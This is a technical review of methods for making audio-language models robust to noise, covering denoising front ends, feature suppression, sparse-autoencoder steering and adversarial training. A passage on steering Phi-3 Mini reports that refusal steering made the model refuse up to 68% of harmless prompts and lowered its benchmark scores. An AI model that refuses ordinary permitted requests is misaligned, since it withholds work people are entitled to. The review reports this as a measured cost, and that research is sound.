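The answer to a question about speech may depend on the voice rather than the words. For example, speaker verification systems decide whether two recordings come from the same person. A neural network turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice, and the system accepts the pair if the embeddings are similar enough. Researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. Random guessing would give an EER of 50%.

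In *A Framework for Robust Speaker Verification in Highly Noisy Environments*, Katav, Moshe and Cohen (2025) tested two verification networks on YouTube recordings of celebrities. They added three kinds of noise at levels from 0 to −20 dB, then denoised the noisy recordings with the neural network DeepFilterNet3. The table gives some of the EERs before and after denoising.

| Added noise | ECAPA-TDNN | SpeakerNet |
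|---|---|---|
| General noise, 0 dB | 3.31% → 7.68% | 9.70% → 13.45% |
| General noise, −10 dB | 12.53% → 19.08% | 26.19% → 25.12% |
| Music, 0 dB | 4.96% → 8.31% | 12.42% → 14.62% |
| Music, −10 dB | 28.41% → 27.38% | 36.82% → 33.72% |
| Many voices, 0 dB | 19.13% → 23.16% | 20.24% → 24.79% |
| Many voices, −10 dB | 45.15% → 45.50% | 43.85% → 44.77% |

Denoising raised the EER in 18 of the 30 combinations and lowered it in 12, all of which had an EER above 23% without denoising. Speech recognisers showed a similar pattern. The gains in EER are of little practical use, because an error rate of 23% is too high for a task such as securing a bank account.

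Katav and colleagues then trained a small network to combine the embeddings of the noisy and denoised recordings. The network helped in the heaviest noise. With many voices at −10 dB, for example, it lowered ECAPA-TDNN's EER from 45.15% to 38.47%. But with general noise at 0 dB, the EER rose from 3.31% to 9.43%, worse than with denoising alone. They had trained the network only on SNRs of 0 dB and below, so 0 dB was the mildest noise in its training data.

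In *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents*, Gautam (2026) inserted a second person's voice into the silences of 400 real customer calls. The networks had to tell the caller from the second speaker using utterances of about a second or less. Even without denoising, the four usable networks had equal error rates (EERs) between 28.69% and 29.83%. An earlier version of DeepFilterNet raised these by 2.03 to 4.89 percentage points. Another denoiser, DTLN, raised the EER for three networks and lowered it slightly for the fourth, from 29.78% to 29.33%.

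Part of the rise in EER with DeepFilterNet may come from a change in which utterances were tested. A voice detector cut each call into utterances, and after denoising it missed about 360 of the original 7,607 because quiet background speech had become too faint to detect. On a live call, missing those utterances would be an advantage, since an automated agent would never reply to them, but the EER doesn't measure this benefit.

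Gautam recommends splitting the audio after capture, so that verification receives the raw recording and any denoising applies only to the copy for transcription. This keeps preprocessing meant for one task from affecting the other, and it adds little overhead.

Blending in the original recording helps here too. Gan, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *UNet-Based Fusion and Exponential Moving Average Adaptation for Noise-Robust Speaker Recognition*, found that at −5 dB the EER fell as the enhanced signal's share of the blend rose to about half, and climbed sharply beyond that. They also trained a network to combine the noisy recording with the outputs of two denoisers. Without the noisy recording, its EER rose from 7.66% to 8.49% in general noise and from 17.04% to 22.57% with many voices. Evidently, both denoisers remove some of the same information about the voice.

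*Mitigating Over-Suppression in Speech Enhancement via Inference-Time Rethink-and-Refine Correction Module* (Qu, Chen and Hirschberg, 2026) measured the damage to voices and words on the same recordings. It used an enhancer called SEMamba and compared each speaker embedding with that of the clean speech. A smaller distance means the voice is better preserved.

| Test set | Distance, noisy → enhanced | WER, noisy → enhanced |
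|---|---|---|
| URGENT 2025 | 0.209 → 0.228 | 93.3% → 226.4% |
| URGENT 2024 | 0.195 → 0.216 | 32.1% → 79.0% |
| Podcasts, 4 dB | 0.163 → 0.192 | 21.1% → 38.9% |
| Podcasts, 8 dB | 0.136 → 0.170 | 16.0% → 27.1% |
| VCTK-DEMAND | 0.147 → 0.099 | 8.1% → 3.2% |

Enhancement degraded both the speaker's voice and the words on four test sets, and improved both on the fifth, VCTK-DEMAND, whose noise resembled the enhancer's training data. So on unfamiliar recordings, enhancement can damage both instead of trading the speaker's identity for clearer words.

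Qu and colleagues also tried choosing a separate blending weight for each word or speech sound. This moved the embedding closer to that of clean speech on every test set, but on three of the five, the noisy recording's embedding was still closer. Their method chooses weights by predicted listening quality and similarity to Whisper's activations, neither of which directly measures whether the voice is still recognisable.

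### Recognising how the speaker feels

Emotion recognition depends on both the words and the way someone says them. Combei (2025), in *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition*, studied both using MELD, a collection of short conversational clips with seven emotion labels. In the first experiment, pre-trained speech models turned each clip into activations, and a small classifier predicted the emotion from them. Combei then repeated the experiment on clips denoised with Demucs. The score was weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and falsely detected emotions.

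Denoising lowered the highest layer score of XLS-R, the best of the speech models, from 48.89 to 46.62. Combei reports that denoising made all the speech models worse, but wav2vec-BERT's highest layer score rose from 48.00 to 48.81, so the harm is less consistent than the paper suggests.

Combei's explanation is that Demucs removed subtle non-verbal sounds that convey emotion. A second experiment suggests that lost words also matter. Whisper transcribed the clips, and the classifier used a language model's activations for the text. The best score fell from 51.73 to 48.82 after denoising. Transcripts leave out tone of voice and most sighs, so errors in the words must explain most of this fall. The classifier scored 60.9 with MELD's human transcripts, so transcription errors clearly matter for this task.

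Enhancement can help emotion recognition when the noise is severe enough. *Joint Learning using Mixture-of-Expert-Based Representation for Speech Enhancement and Robust Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes earlier work in which an enhancement front end improved accuracy, particularly at low SNRs. It also warns that the quality scores used to develop enhancers were not designed to capture emotional cues.

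### Choosing what to remove from the user's question

If noise depends on the question, a front end could read the question first. Yin, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Focus Then Listen*, built one that works in three steps:

1. A separator splits the recording into a speech track and a track with everything else.
2. A language model, called the router, reads the user's instruction and answers "speech", "non-speech" or "mixture". Its prompt tells it to choose "mixture" whenever it is unsure or both tracks might help.
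3. The system blends the chosen track with the raw recording and passes the result to the LALM. If the router chose "mixture", the LALM receives the raw recording unchanged.

The blend is a form of observation adding that gives the chosen track a weight of 0.5 for speech and 0.9 for non-speech. With a perfect separator, the speech setting would leave all other sounds at half their amplitude (a 6 dB reduction), and the non-speech setting would leave speech at a tenth of its amplitude (a 20 dB reduction).

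Yin and colleagues tested the system on transcription and on audio tagging, in which the LALM lists the non-speech sounds it detects. They scored tagging by mean average precision (0 to 100%, higher is better). In the table, "clean" means the recording contains only the kind of sound the task targets, and −10 dB means the other kind has ten times the power of the target sound.

| LALM | WER, clean | WER, −10 dB | Tagging, clean | Tagging, −10 dB |
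|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2.18% → 2.17% | 27.45% → 25.39% | 38.80% → 39.28% | 27.36% → 31.56% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 2.61% → 2.61% | 31.67% → 28.41% | 36.34% → 36.64% | 16.34% → 20.75% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2.16% → 2.23% | 20.42% → 18.61% | 44.43% → 44.27% | 31.33% → 37.27% |

Every LALM improved on both tasks in heavy interference. The largest losses on clean input were 0.07 points of WER and 0.16 points of tagging precision, both for Qwen3-Omni. This is good evidence that a front end can help with opposite kinds of question with almost no loss on clean recordings, provided that what it removes as noise depends on the question.

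The blend is essential for transcription. At −10 dB, Qwen3-Omni's WER was 29.12% on the separated speech alone, compared with 20.42% on the raw recording. For tagging, the separated track alone works better. Fun-Audio-Chat scored 29.30% on it, compared with 20.75% on the blend. Separation artifacts seem to harm tagging less than leftover speech does.

Yin and colleagues kept a tenth of the raw recording in the non-speech blend so that speech would still be present if the router made a mistake. They describe the resulting loss as small, and for two of the LALMs it was less than half a point at −10 dB. For Fun-Audio-Chat, though, the safeguard removed about two-thirds of the possible gain. They also chose both weights on the same benchmark on which they report results, so the gains may be a little smaller elsewhere.

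### Better separation and better routing

The choice of separator also matters. Yin and colleagues compared their own separator, SNSep, with SE-Mamba (the enhancer design that Qu and colleagues tested) and SAM-Audio. They applied the same kind of blend after each one. These are the results for Audio Flamingo 3 at −10 dB.

| Separator | WER | Tagging precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.45% | 27.36% |
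| SAM-Audio | 28.72% | 31.98% |
| SE-Mamba | 23.83% | 33.67% |
| SNSep | 25.39% | 31.56% |

The same separator can help one task and hurt another. SAM-Audio made transcription slightly worse, even with half of the raw recording mixed in, but improved tagging. SNSep had a slightly better signal-to-distortion ratio than SE-Mamba when separating tracks in most conditions, but its word error rate was higher.

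One spoken sentence, mixed with other sounds at 5 dB, suggests a reason. Audio Flamingo 3 had a WER of 10.71% on the raw mixture, 3.57% after SNSep and zero after SE-Mamba, even though SNSep's output had the higher signal-to-distortion ratio. SNSep had weakened the lowest frequencies, which contain the pitch of the voice. Blending half of the raw mixture back in lowered the signal-to-distortion ratio from 8.48 to 6.45 dB but brought the WER to zero. One example can only illustrate the mechanism, but the result is consistent with the experiments on artifacts and observation adding.

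The router made less difference than one might expect. Yin and colleagues tested it on 130 questions that require reasoning about speech and 130 about other sounds. One router, the language model Qwen3-8B, chose "mixture" for every question about non-speech sounds, so the front end had no effect. ChatGPT 5.2 chose the right track for 47.7% of those questions. The researchers also simulated a perfect router by supplying the correct choice every time. The table gives Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on the non-speech questions.

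| Level of the non-speech sound relative to speech | No front end | ChatGPT 5.2 as router | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speech | 43.1% | 41.5% | 42.3% |
| 10 dB | 35.4% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| 5 dB | 38.5% | 43.1% | 40.8% |
| 0 dB | 37.7% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| −5 dB | 36.2% | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| −10 dB | 34.6% | 38.5% | 38.5% |

Perfect routing did no better than ChatGPT 5.2 at any level with interfering speech, and at 5 dB it did worse. Yin and colleagues suggest that reasoning is more sensitive than tagging to distortion and missing context. They may be right, but each question is worth 0.8 points, so the gap at 5 dB comes from only three questions. It is safer to conclude that this test is too small to show how much routing accuracy matters.

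Dividing sound into speech and non-speech also causes problems that no router can fix. The router's prompt assigns questions about emotion to the speech track but classifies laughter as non-speech, so the system would turn down laughter when asked how someone feels. Yin and colleagues did not test emotion recognition, where this could be a serious loss.

Some audio systems estimate the background as a separate output instead of deleting it. *DeepASA* (2025) describes a network that separates and classifies several sounds at once. Adding a part that estimates background noise raised the share of domestic sounds the network classified correctly from 49.4% to 64.9%, and most other classes also improved. The noise estimate helped the network tell foreground sounds from the background, which a speech enhancer would have discarded.

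### Letting the model decide when to denoise

A router decides from the question alone, before any model has processed the recording. *Thinking with Sound* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the LALM itself decide as it reasons. At each of up to five steps, the model either continues its written reasoning or calls an audio tool, such as a denoiser or a volume normaliser, and receives the processed recording. The method needs no extra training because it relies on tool-calling skills the models already have.

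The researchers tested five LALMs on emotion recognition with MELD. They also made a harder set of 1,000 clips by adding noise and echo and changing the pitch and speed.

| LALM | Clean clips, without → with tools | Altered clips, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 50.18% → 51.43% | 27.44% → 52.17% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 47.65% → 49.21% | 12.36% → 48.97% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 48.33% → 49.81% | 18.71% → 50.16% |
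| Voxtral 3B | 44.95% → 45.38% | 30.05% → 41.43% |
| Voxtral 24B | 51.62% → 53.14% | 24.55% → 49.49% |

None of the models lost accuracy on the clean clips, which is encouraging because Combei found that denoising every MELD clip usually lowered scores. Denoising was also the most useful kind of tool on the altered clips. Removing it lowered Qwen2.5-Omni 7B's accuracy from 48.97% to 33.17%.

The size of the gains is less convincing, because the baselines are suspiciously low. Picking one of the seven emotions at random would score about 14%, more than the 12.36% that Qwen2.5-Omni 7B achieved. The alterations also seem too limited to explain such a low score, since the noise was never stronger than the speech and each of the four alterations had only a 30% chance of being applied. If those chances were independent and the researchers kept every clip, about 24% of the clips would have been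 unaltered. At the model's usual accuracy, those clips would have contributed 11.4 of the 12.36 points, so the model would have been wrong on almost every altered clip. Some other fault, such as answers in the wrong format, may explain part of the low score, and the gains may therefore overstate how much acoustic damage the tools repaired.

The main comparison is also against using no tools rather than denoising every clip, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of letting the model choose. The extra steps made Qwen2.5-Omni 7B about 2.3 times slower than it was with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. That delay may be acceptable for analysing a stored recording, but it would be noticeable in a live conversation.

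## Removing noise-related features inside the model

A front end has to separate noise from useful sound before the model processes the audio. Feature-level suppression works later, on the model's activations, where the two may be easier to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues proposed such a method for LALMs in January 2026. Their score, Signal Embedding Energy (SEE), estimates how much of the activations is noise, and their suppression step, Signal Embedding Energy Neutralization (SEEN), subtracts that part.

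### How SEEN finds and subtracts noise

A developer runs the first four steps once, and the model then applies the fifth to every recording.

1. **Collect activations.** Run the model on a set of clean requests and a set of pure noises. At each layer $\ell$, average each recording's activations over time to get one vector per recording. The clean vectors form the rows of a matrix $S_\ell$, and the noise vectors form the rows of $N_\ell$.
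2. **Choose layers.** For each layer, calculate the size of the difference $S_\ell - N_\ell$ and the cosine similarity of the two matrices. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Find the first layer where both numbers are above their averages over all layers, and use that layer and every later one. In the three LALMs tested, these were the last layers of the audio encoder.
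3. **Find the main directions.** Apply singular value decomposition to each matrix. This lists directions in order of how much of the activations lie along them. Keep the top directions that together account for 95% of the energy.
4. **Drop the shared directions.** Discard any noise direction whose cosine similarity with a main clean direction is 0.1 or more. The remaining noise directions are at least 84 degrees from every main clean direction, and they form the columns of a matrix $Q_\ell$.
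5. **Subtract.** Replace each activation vector $a$ in the chosen layers with

$$\tilde{a} = a - \lambda\, a\, Q_\ell Q_\ell^{\top}$$

The term $a\,Q_\ell Q_\ell^{\top}$ is the part of $a$ that lies along the noise directions, and the strength $\lambda$ is normally 1, which removes all of it. SEE measures the same part as a share of the total energy, averaged over time and over the chosen layers:

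$$\mathrm{SEE} = \text{average of } \frac{\|a\,Q_\ell\|^2}{\|a\|^2}$$

The method adds almost no computing time, but it needs noise-only recordings from the place where people will use the model. Zhang and colleagues used 50 such clips and note that these are hard to collect where the noise varies a lot.

### Separable and overlapping noise

Suppose an activation has only three numbers. Speech determines the first, the second is zero in clean recordings, and a faint dog bark determines the third. A clean recording gives (3, 0, 0.5). Speech accounts for 97% of its energy, so the only main clean direction is the speech axis. We then add noise of strength 5 along one of three directions and subtract that direction with $\lambda = 1$.

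| Noise direction | Noisy activation | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0), separate from both sounds | (3, 5, 0.5) | (3, 0, 0.5) |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0), overlaps with speech | (6, 4, 0.5) | (1.92, −1.44, 0.5) |
| (0, 0.8, 0.6), overlaps with the bark | (3, 4, 3.5) | (3, −0.24, 0.32) |

If the noise is separable from speech, subtraction removes it and restores the clean activation exactly. When the noise overlaps with speech, subtraction still removes all the noise, but the speech value falls from 3 to 1.92. A later layer that detects a word by checking whether this value is above 2.5 would detect it in the noisy activation but miss it after subtraction. SEEN's cosine rule prevents this error because SEEN would not remove a noise direction with a similarity of 0.6 to the speech axis, but this also leaves the noise in the activation.

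The rule doesn't protect the bark, because the noise direction in the last row is at right angles to speech and so passes the test. SEEN therefore removes 36% of the bark along with the noise. It would do the same to a clean recording, where (3, 0, 0.5) also becomes (3, −0.24, 0.32). The earlier example with 100 coefficients has the same problem.

Small overlaps can also add up. Removing one noise direction whose cosine similarity with a speech direction is just under 0.1 takes away less than 1% of the energy along that speech direction. But 50 noise clips can yield up to 50 noise directions at right angles to one another, and removing them all would, in the worst case, take away almost half of that energy.

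### What the original tests showed

Zhang and colleagues tested SEEN on 300 questions each about music, environmental sounds and speech, with noise at −10 dB. Their main measure was GSR, or agreement with the untouched model's answers on clean audio. They report three main results:

- SEE and GSR have a correlation of 0.98 in size. It is negative, since more noise in the activations goes with less agreement.
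- SEEN's GSR is 6.7 points higher on average than that of four denoising front ends.
- On clean recordings, SEEN leaves between 96% and 100% of answers unchanged.

The correlation shows that SEE tracks the amount of noise, as would any quantity that rises steadily as noise is added. It doesn't show that lowering SEE will improve the answers. On music questions, wavelet denoising brought Qwen2.5-Omni's SEE down from 2.46 to 0.39, close to the clean level of 0.35, yet GSR fell from 76.0% to 67.7%. SEEN pushes SEE down to 0.015, far below the clean level. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this drop is not very informative, because SEEN subtracts what SEE measures.

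The 6.7-point advantage mostly reflects how badly the front ends did. According to the paper's figures, leaving the noisy recordings alone would have beaten those front ends by 6.6 points on average. Compared with no intervention, SEEN raised GSR on music by 0.3 to 1.0 points, or one to three questions out of 300. Across all nine combinations of model and subject, the average gain was 0.7 points, and no gain exceeded four questions. All nine changes were gains, so the effect may be real, but it is tiny.

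One reason may be that SEEN removes very little. SEE is defined as a share of energy, so it can't exceed 1, and the paper's larger values must be on another scale. If they are percentages, the noise directions hold only about 1% to 4% of the energy in these noisy activations. Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason: strong noise destroys information in the recording itself, and no subtraction can restore it.

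### A later test by correct answers

Luo and colleagues also used SEEN as a baseline for EchoDistill and counted correct answers on about 1,200 questions per subject. The SEEN and EchoDistill papers share two authors, Liang Lin and Zhenhong Zhou, so Luo and colleagues are less likely than usual to have misunderstood SEEN. But researchers who propose a new method have less reason to tune an old one. The table shows both evaluations, with changes in percentage points relative to no intervention.

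| Questions about | LALM | GSR in noise, Zhang and colleagues | Same answer on clean audio, Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy in noise, Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Step-Audio-2-mini | +0.3 | 98.0% | −2.2 |
| Music | Qwen2.5-Omni | +1.0 | 97.7% | −0.1 |
| Music | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | +0.7 | 99.0% | 0.0 |
| Sound | Step-Audio-2-mini | +0.7 | 99.0% | −3.7 |
| Sound | Qwen2.5-Omni | +1.3 | 99.7% | +1.2 |
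| Sound | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | +0.9 | 98.7% | −0.4 |
| Speech | Step-Audio-2-mini | +0.7 | 96.3% | −4.1 |
| Speech | Qwen2.5-Omni | +0.7 | 99.0% | −1.0 |
| Speech | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | +0.3 | 98.0% | +0.6 |

Averaged over the three subjects, SEEN changed accuracy by −3.30 points on Step-Audio-2-mini, +0.02 on Qwen2.5-Omni and +0.09 on MiniCPM-o 2.6. The same paper gives a confidence interval of about ±1.2 points for another comparison on 3,600 questions. By that standard, the loss on Step-Audio-2-mini is real, and the other two changes can't be distinguished from no effect.

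On Step-Audio-2-mini's sound questions, accuracy fell by 3.67 points while GSR rose by 6.74. This is possible because GSR measures consistency regardless of correctness, and because Luo and colleagues compare the model's answers under noise with its clean answers when SEEN is switched on. Zhang and colleagues' older definition uses the clean answers of the unmodified model instead, and by that definition agreement also fell, from 70.42% to 67.25%.

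### Must suppression cost something?

Luo and colleagues argue in their introduction that suppressing features can damage a model. They say only that aggressive suppression "may" do so. A stronger version, in which it always must, would go like this:

1. Noise and useful sound are entangled, meaning that they share directions in the activations.
2. Removing the noise therefore removes some useful sound.
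3. The altered activations are also unlike those that later layers learned to use.
4. So the model gets worse at something.

There is decent evidence for entanglement. Zhang and colleagues found few usable noise directions in the early and middle thirds of the layers, as we would expect if noise and content overlap there. The extent of the overlap differs between models. On clean recordings, Step-Audio-2-mini had SEE scores between 2.1 and 2.7, compared with 0.4 to 1.2 for the other two LALMs. Much of what SEEN identifies as noise in Step-Audio-2-mini is therefore present even without added noise, and this is the model that SEEN harmed. With only three models, this could be a coincidence.

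Sparse autoencoders allow a finer look at a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few items from a long list of learned features. For the small version of Whisper, the list has 6,144 features, and about 50 are active at any moment. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Whisper and HuBERT, another speech model, and found features for particular noises, laughter and whispering. To erase a concept, they had to remove between 19% and 27% of the features. They consider this effective separation, but it is still a lot to remove, and some of those features probably do other things too.

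Whether suppression removes useful sound in practice is less clear. Zhang and colleagues warn that "overly aggressive neutralization could remove task-relevant information", and that averaging over time may miss brief events and tone of voice. Their own experiments provide little evidence of this. Raising the cosine limit from 0.1 to 1 switches off the protection for shared directions, so SEEN subtracts every main noise direction. On noisy music questions, this lowered MiniCPM-o's GSR from 85.0% to 83.7%, raised Qwen2.5-Omni's from 77.0% to 77.3%, and lowered Step-Audio-2-mini's from 82.7% to 82.3%. The largest change amounts to four questions. Speech would have been a better test, since on Step-Audio-2-mini SEEN changed more answers to clean audio for speech than for any other task.

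The claim about unfamiliar activations also has some support. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between noisy activations and clean ones from the same recording, before and after SEEN. At −10 dB, SEEN moved Qwen2.5-Omni's activations slightly closer to the clean ones in all three subjects. It moved Step-Audio-2-mini's slightly further away in all three (on speech, similarity fell from 0.81 to 0.79), which matches the later accuracy results for this model. At 20 dB, where there is little noise to remove, SEEN moved the activations away from the clean ones in all nine combinations. Operators should probably switch SEEN off in quiet conditions.

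Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a small loss can be outweighed or can affect something no task needs. One counterexample involves Whisper, which often writes fluent sentences when a recording contains no speech. AudioSAE reduced these false detections by 70% by shifting selected features, with a negligible rise in WER.

Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) then tested this on a larger scale in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the features which non-speech clips would make Whisper hallucinate. To steer the model, they divided the features that predicted hallucination by a constant, multiplied the features that predicted its absence by the same constant, and converted the result back into activations. On 26,963 test clips, the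 hallucination rate fell from 72.63% to 14.11% for the small Whisper model and from 86.88% to 27.33% for large-v3. WER on real speech rose only a little. Changing sparse features also worked better than adding a single direction to the raw activations.

Noise suppression may not produce the same result, for two reasons. First, the hallucination rates measure how often Whisper's internal scores classed a clip as speech, so they don't directly count invented sentences. More importantly, the clips contained no speech to damage, whereas noise suppression has to work on recordings that contain both speech and noise.

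The argument still implies a limit on the gain. A method that removes only directions clean recordings don't use will do little harm, but it leaves all the noise in the shared directions. Removing that noise would also remove useful sound. SEEN's tiny gains on two of the three models fit this account.

### Amplifying useful neurons instead

Another option is to strengthen the useful parts of the activations and leave the noise alone. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Side Neuron Identification and Amplification for Acoustic Perception in Large Audio-Language Models*, did this to help LALMs notice how a voice sounds. For each clip, their method, IAAN, runs the audio encoder twice, once on the recording and once on random noise of the same length and similar loudness. It then scores each neuron $i$ by the difference between its peak activations:

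$$s_i = \max_t a_i^{\text{real}}(t) - \max_t a_i^{\text{noise}}(t)$$

The method multiplies the activations of the 50 to 200 highest-scoring neurons by 12 or 16. These neurons make up at most 0.12% of the encoder's 163,840.

The researchers tested this on questions about ten attributes of a voice, such as emotion, age and pitch. In every recording, the words suggest a wrong answer. For example, an angry voice says "my heart is calm and steady".

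| LALM | No intervention | Random neurons amplified | Whole layer amplified | IAAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 13.1% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 7.6% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 29.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | 21.2% | 24.6% | 21.5% | 30.9% |

The controls show that the choice of neurons matters, although random neurons produced about a third of the gain on Kimi-Audio. Amplifying a few neurons twelvefold also takes the encoder well outside its normal range, yet accuracy still rose, so unfamiliar activations don't always lower it. The neurons' location matters too. When Huang and colleagues applied the same rule to neurons in the language model of a version of Audio Flamingo 3 trained to attend to voices, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 40.2%.

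The gains are less impressive when compared with random guessing, which would score 27.5% because nine of the attributes have four answer options and one has two. The LALMs started well below that because they relied on the words, and two of them ended only slightly above it. Part of the improvement may come from relying less on the words. A model that did so would get worse at ordinary questions about what someone said, but the paper doesn't test this.

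Amplification can also have a large alignment tax. On Kimi-Audio, it reduced accuracy on emotion from 83.5% to 18.0%, even though the average over all ten attributes rose by 9.7 points. Huang and colleagues didn't test noisy recordings, so amplification is not yet an alternative to SEEN. But the drop in emotion accuracy shows that changing features in either direction can degrade a model's capabilities.

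### Steering features in text models

Researchers had earlier found a similar loss of capability in text models. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft language model, refuse harmful requests more reliably. They found a sparse feature that was active when the model refused, and held it at a fixed high value on every input. They then measured the model's refusals and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

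| Feature value | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not changed | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain its lower scores. The model got more questions wrong, and on MMLU it chose option C far too often. The loss wasn't specific to safety, since holding a philosophy feature at a high value could lower the scores even more. Steering refusal in Llama 3.1 8B also lowered its scores, with MMLU falling from 68.0% to 59.1%.

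Later work suggests that much of this degradation came from steering every input in the same way. *AlphaSteer* (2025) shows that even a more selective refusal method greatly shifts the activations for harmless prompts, and proposes a null-space constraint to prevent this. The developer collects activations for many harmless prompts and finds the directions in which they have almost no component. The method then calculates its correction only from a prompt's component in those directions. The correction is close to zero for harmless prompts, but it pushes harmful prompts towards refusal because they do have a component in those directions.

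*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models that answer questions about images. Stronger steering made attacks succeed much less often, while the score on a general test of image understanding stayed stable. However, performance on harmless inputs fell slightly when the researchers used too few harmless examples to find the directions. The bark in the three-number example was lost for a similar reason, because it was too faint to count among the main clean directions.

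So the large losses of 2024 were not inevitable. But noise suppression is a harder problem than refusal, because a prompt is usually either harmful or harmless, while a noisy recording contains both speech and noise. A null-space constraint could protect every kind of clean recording in the developer's sample, but it couldn't remove noise from directions those recordings use.

Developers may also be able to predict side effects before they steer. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four language models and recorded how consistent the effect was across texts and how far it spread to other features. To a first approximation, adding a feature's direction $d_f$ with strength $\alpha$ changes another feature $j$ by

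$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla \phi_j^{\top} d_f$$

where $\nabla \phi_j$ is the direction in which feature $j$ is most sensitive. Side effects should therefore be larger when many other features are sensitive along $d_f$, which is the same overlap that causes trouble for SEEN. Simple statistics that Duan calculated in advance did predict the side effects, though the best predictor differed between models. Choosing features by these predictions improved both consistency and spread in GPT-2-small, but only one of the two in Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, and gave a partial benefit in Gemma-2-2B. Duan measured changes in features and outputs, and didn't test whether the chosen features do less damage to scores on benchmarks such as MMLU.

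## Training a model to be robust, and what it costs

Training changes a model's weights, so any loss it causes applies to every input. Researchers first studied this loss closely in image classifiers built to resist deliberate attacks, and most of the theory comes from that work.

### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to see. The main defence is adversarial training, which Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write as:

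$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that is large when the model is wrong. The inner part searches for the change $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Training alternates between the two.

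Researchers measure the size of a change in two main ways. An $\ell_\infty$ limit applies to each colour value separately and is often 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. An $\ell_2$ limit applies to the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using different $\ell_2$ limits. They then tested it on unaltered images.

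| Training limit | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy on training images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.25% | 99.98% |
| 0.25 | 92.77% | 97.23% |
| 1.0 | 81.62% | 86.03% |

Accuracy on clean inputs fell by 13.6 points at the largest limit. It fell by about as much on the images the network had trained on, so overfitting can't explain the loss. The attacks were also small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, spreading a change of 1.0 evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image moves each by less than 0.02.

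Sanyal and colleagues trace part of the loss to rare examples. An ordinary network memorises unusual training images, such as an odd-looking cat, and this helps it recognise similar ones in the test set. The training images that their adversarially trained network got wrong tended to be ones a network can classify only by memorising.

Memorising less helps when some labels are wrong. In another test, the researchers gave random labels to 15% of the images in a collection of handwritten digits. An ordinary network learned every label, while an adversarially trained one failed to learn 997, of which 994 were random. Those 994 were only about a ninth of the random labels, so adversarial training reduced memorisation but did not prevent it.

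### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues describe a simple problem in which some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and −$y$ otherwise. Each of the $d$ weak features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

Suppose $p = 0.95$, $d = 10,000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. A single weak feature has the correct sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

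An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 ($2\eta$) moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is +1, and the classifier is then almost always wrong. The strong feature only moves from 1 to 0.94, so it keeps its sign.

| Classifier relies on | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% |

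Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't avoid the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's error rate without attack is at most $e$, its accuracy under this attack satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

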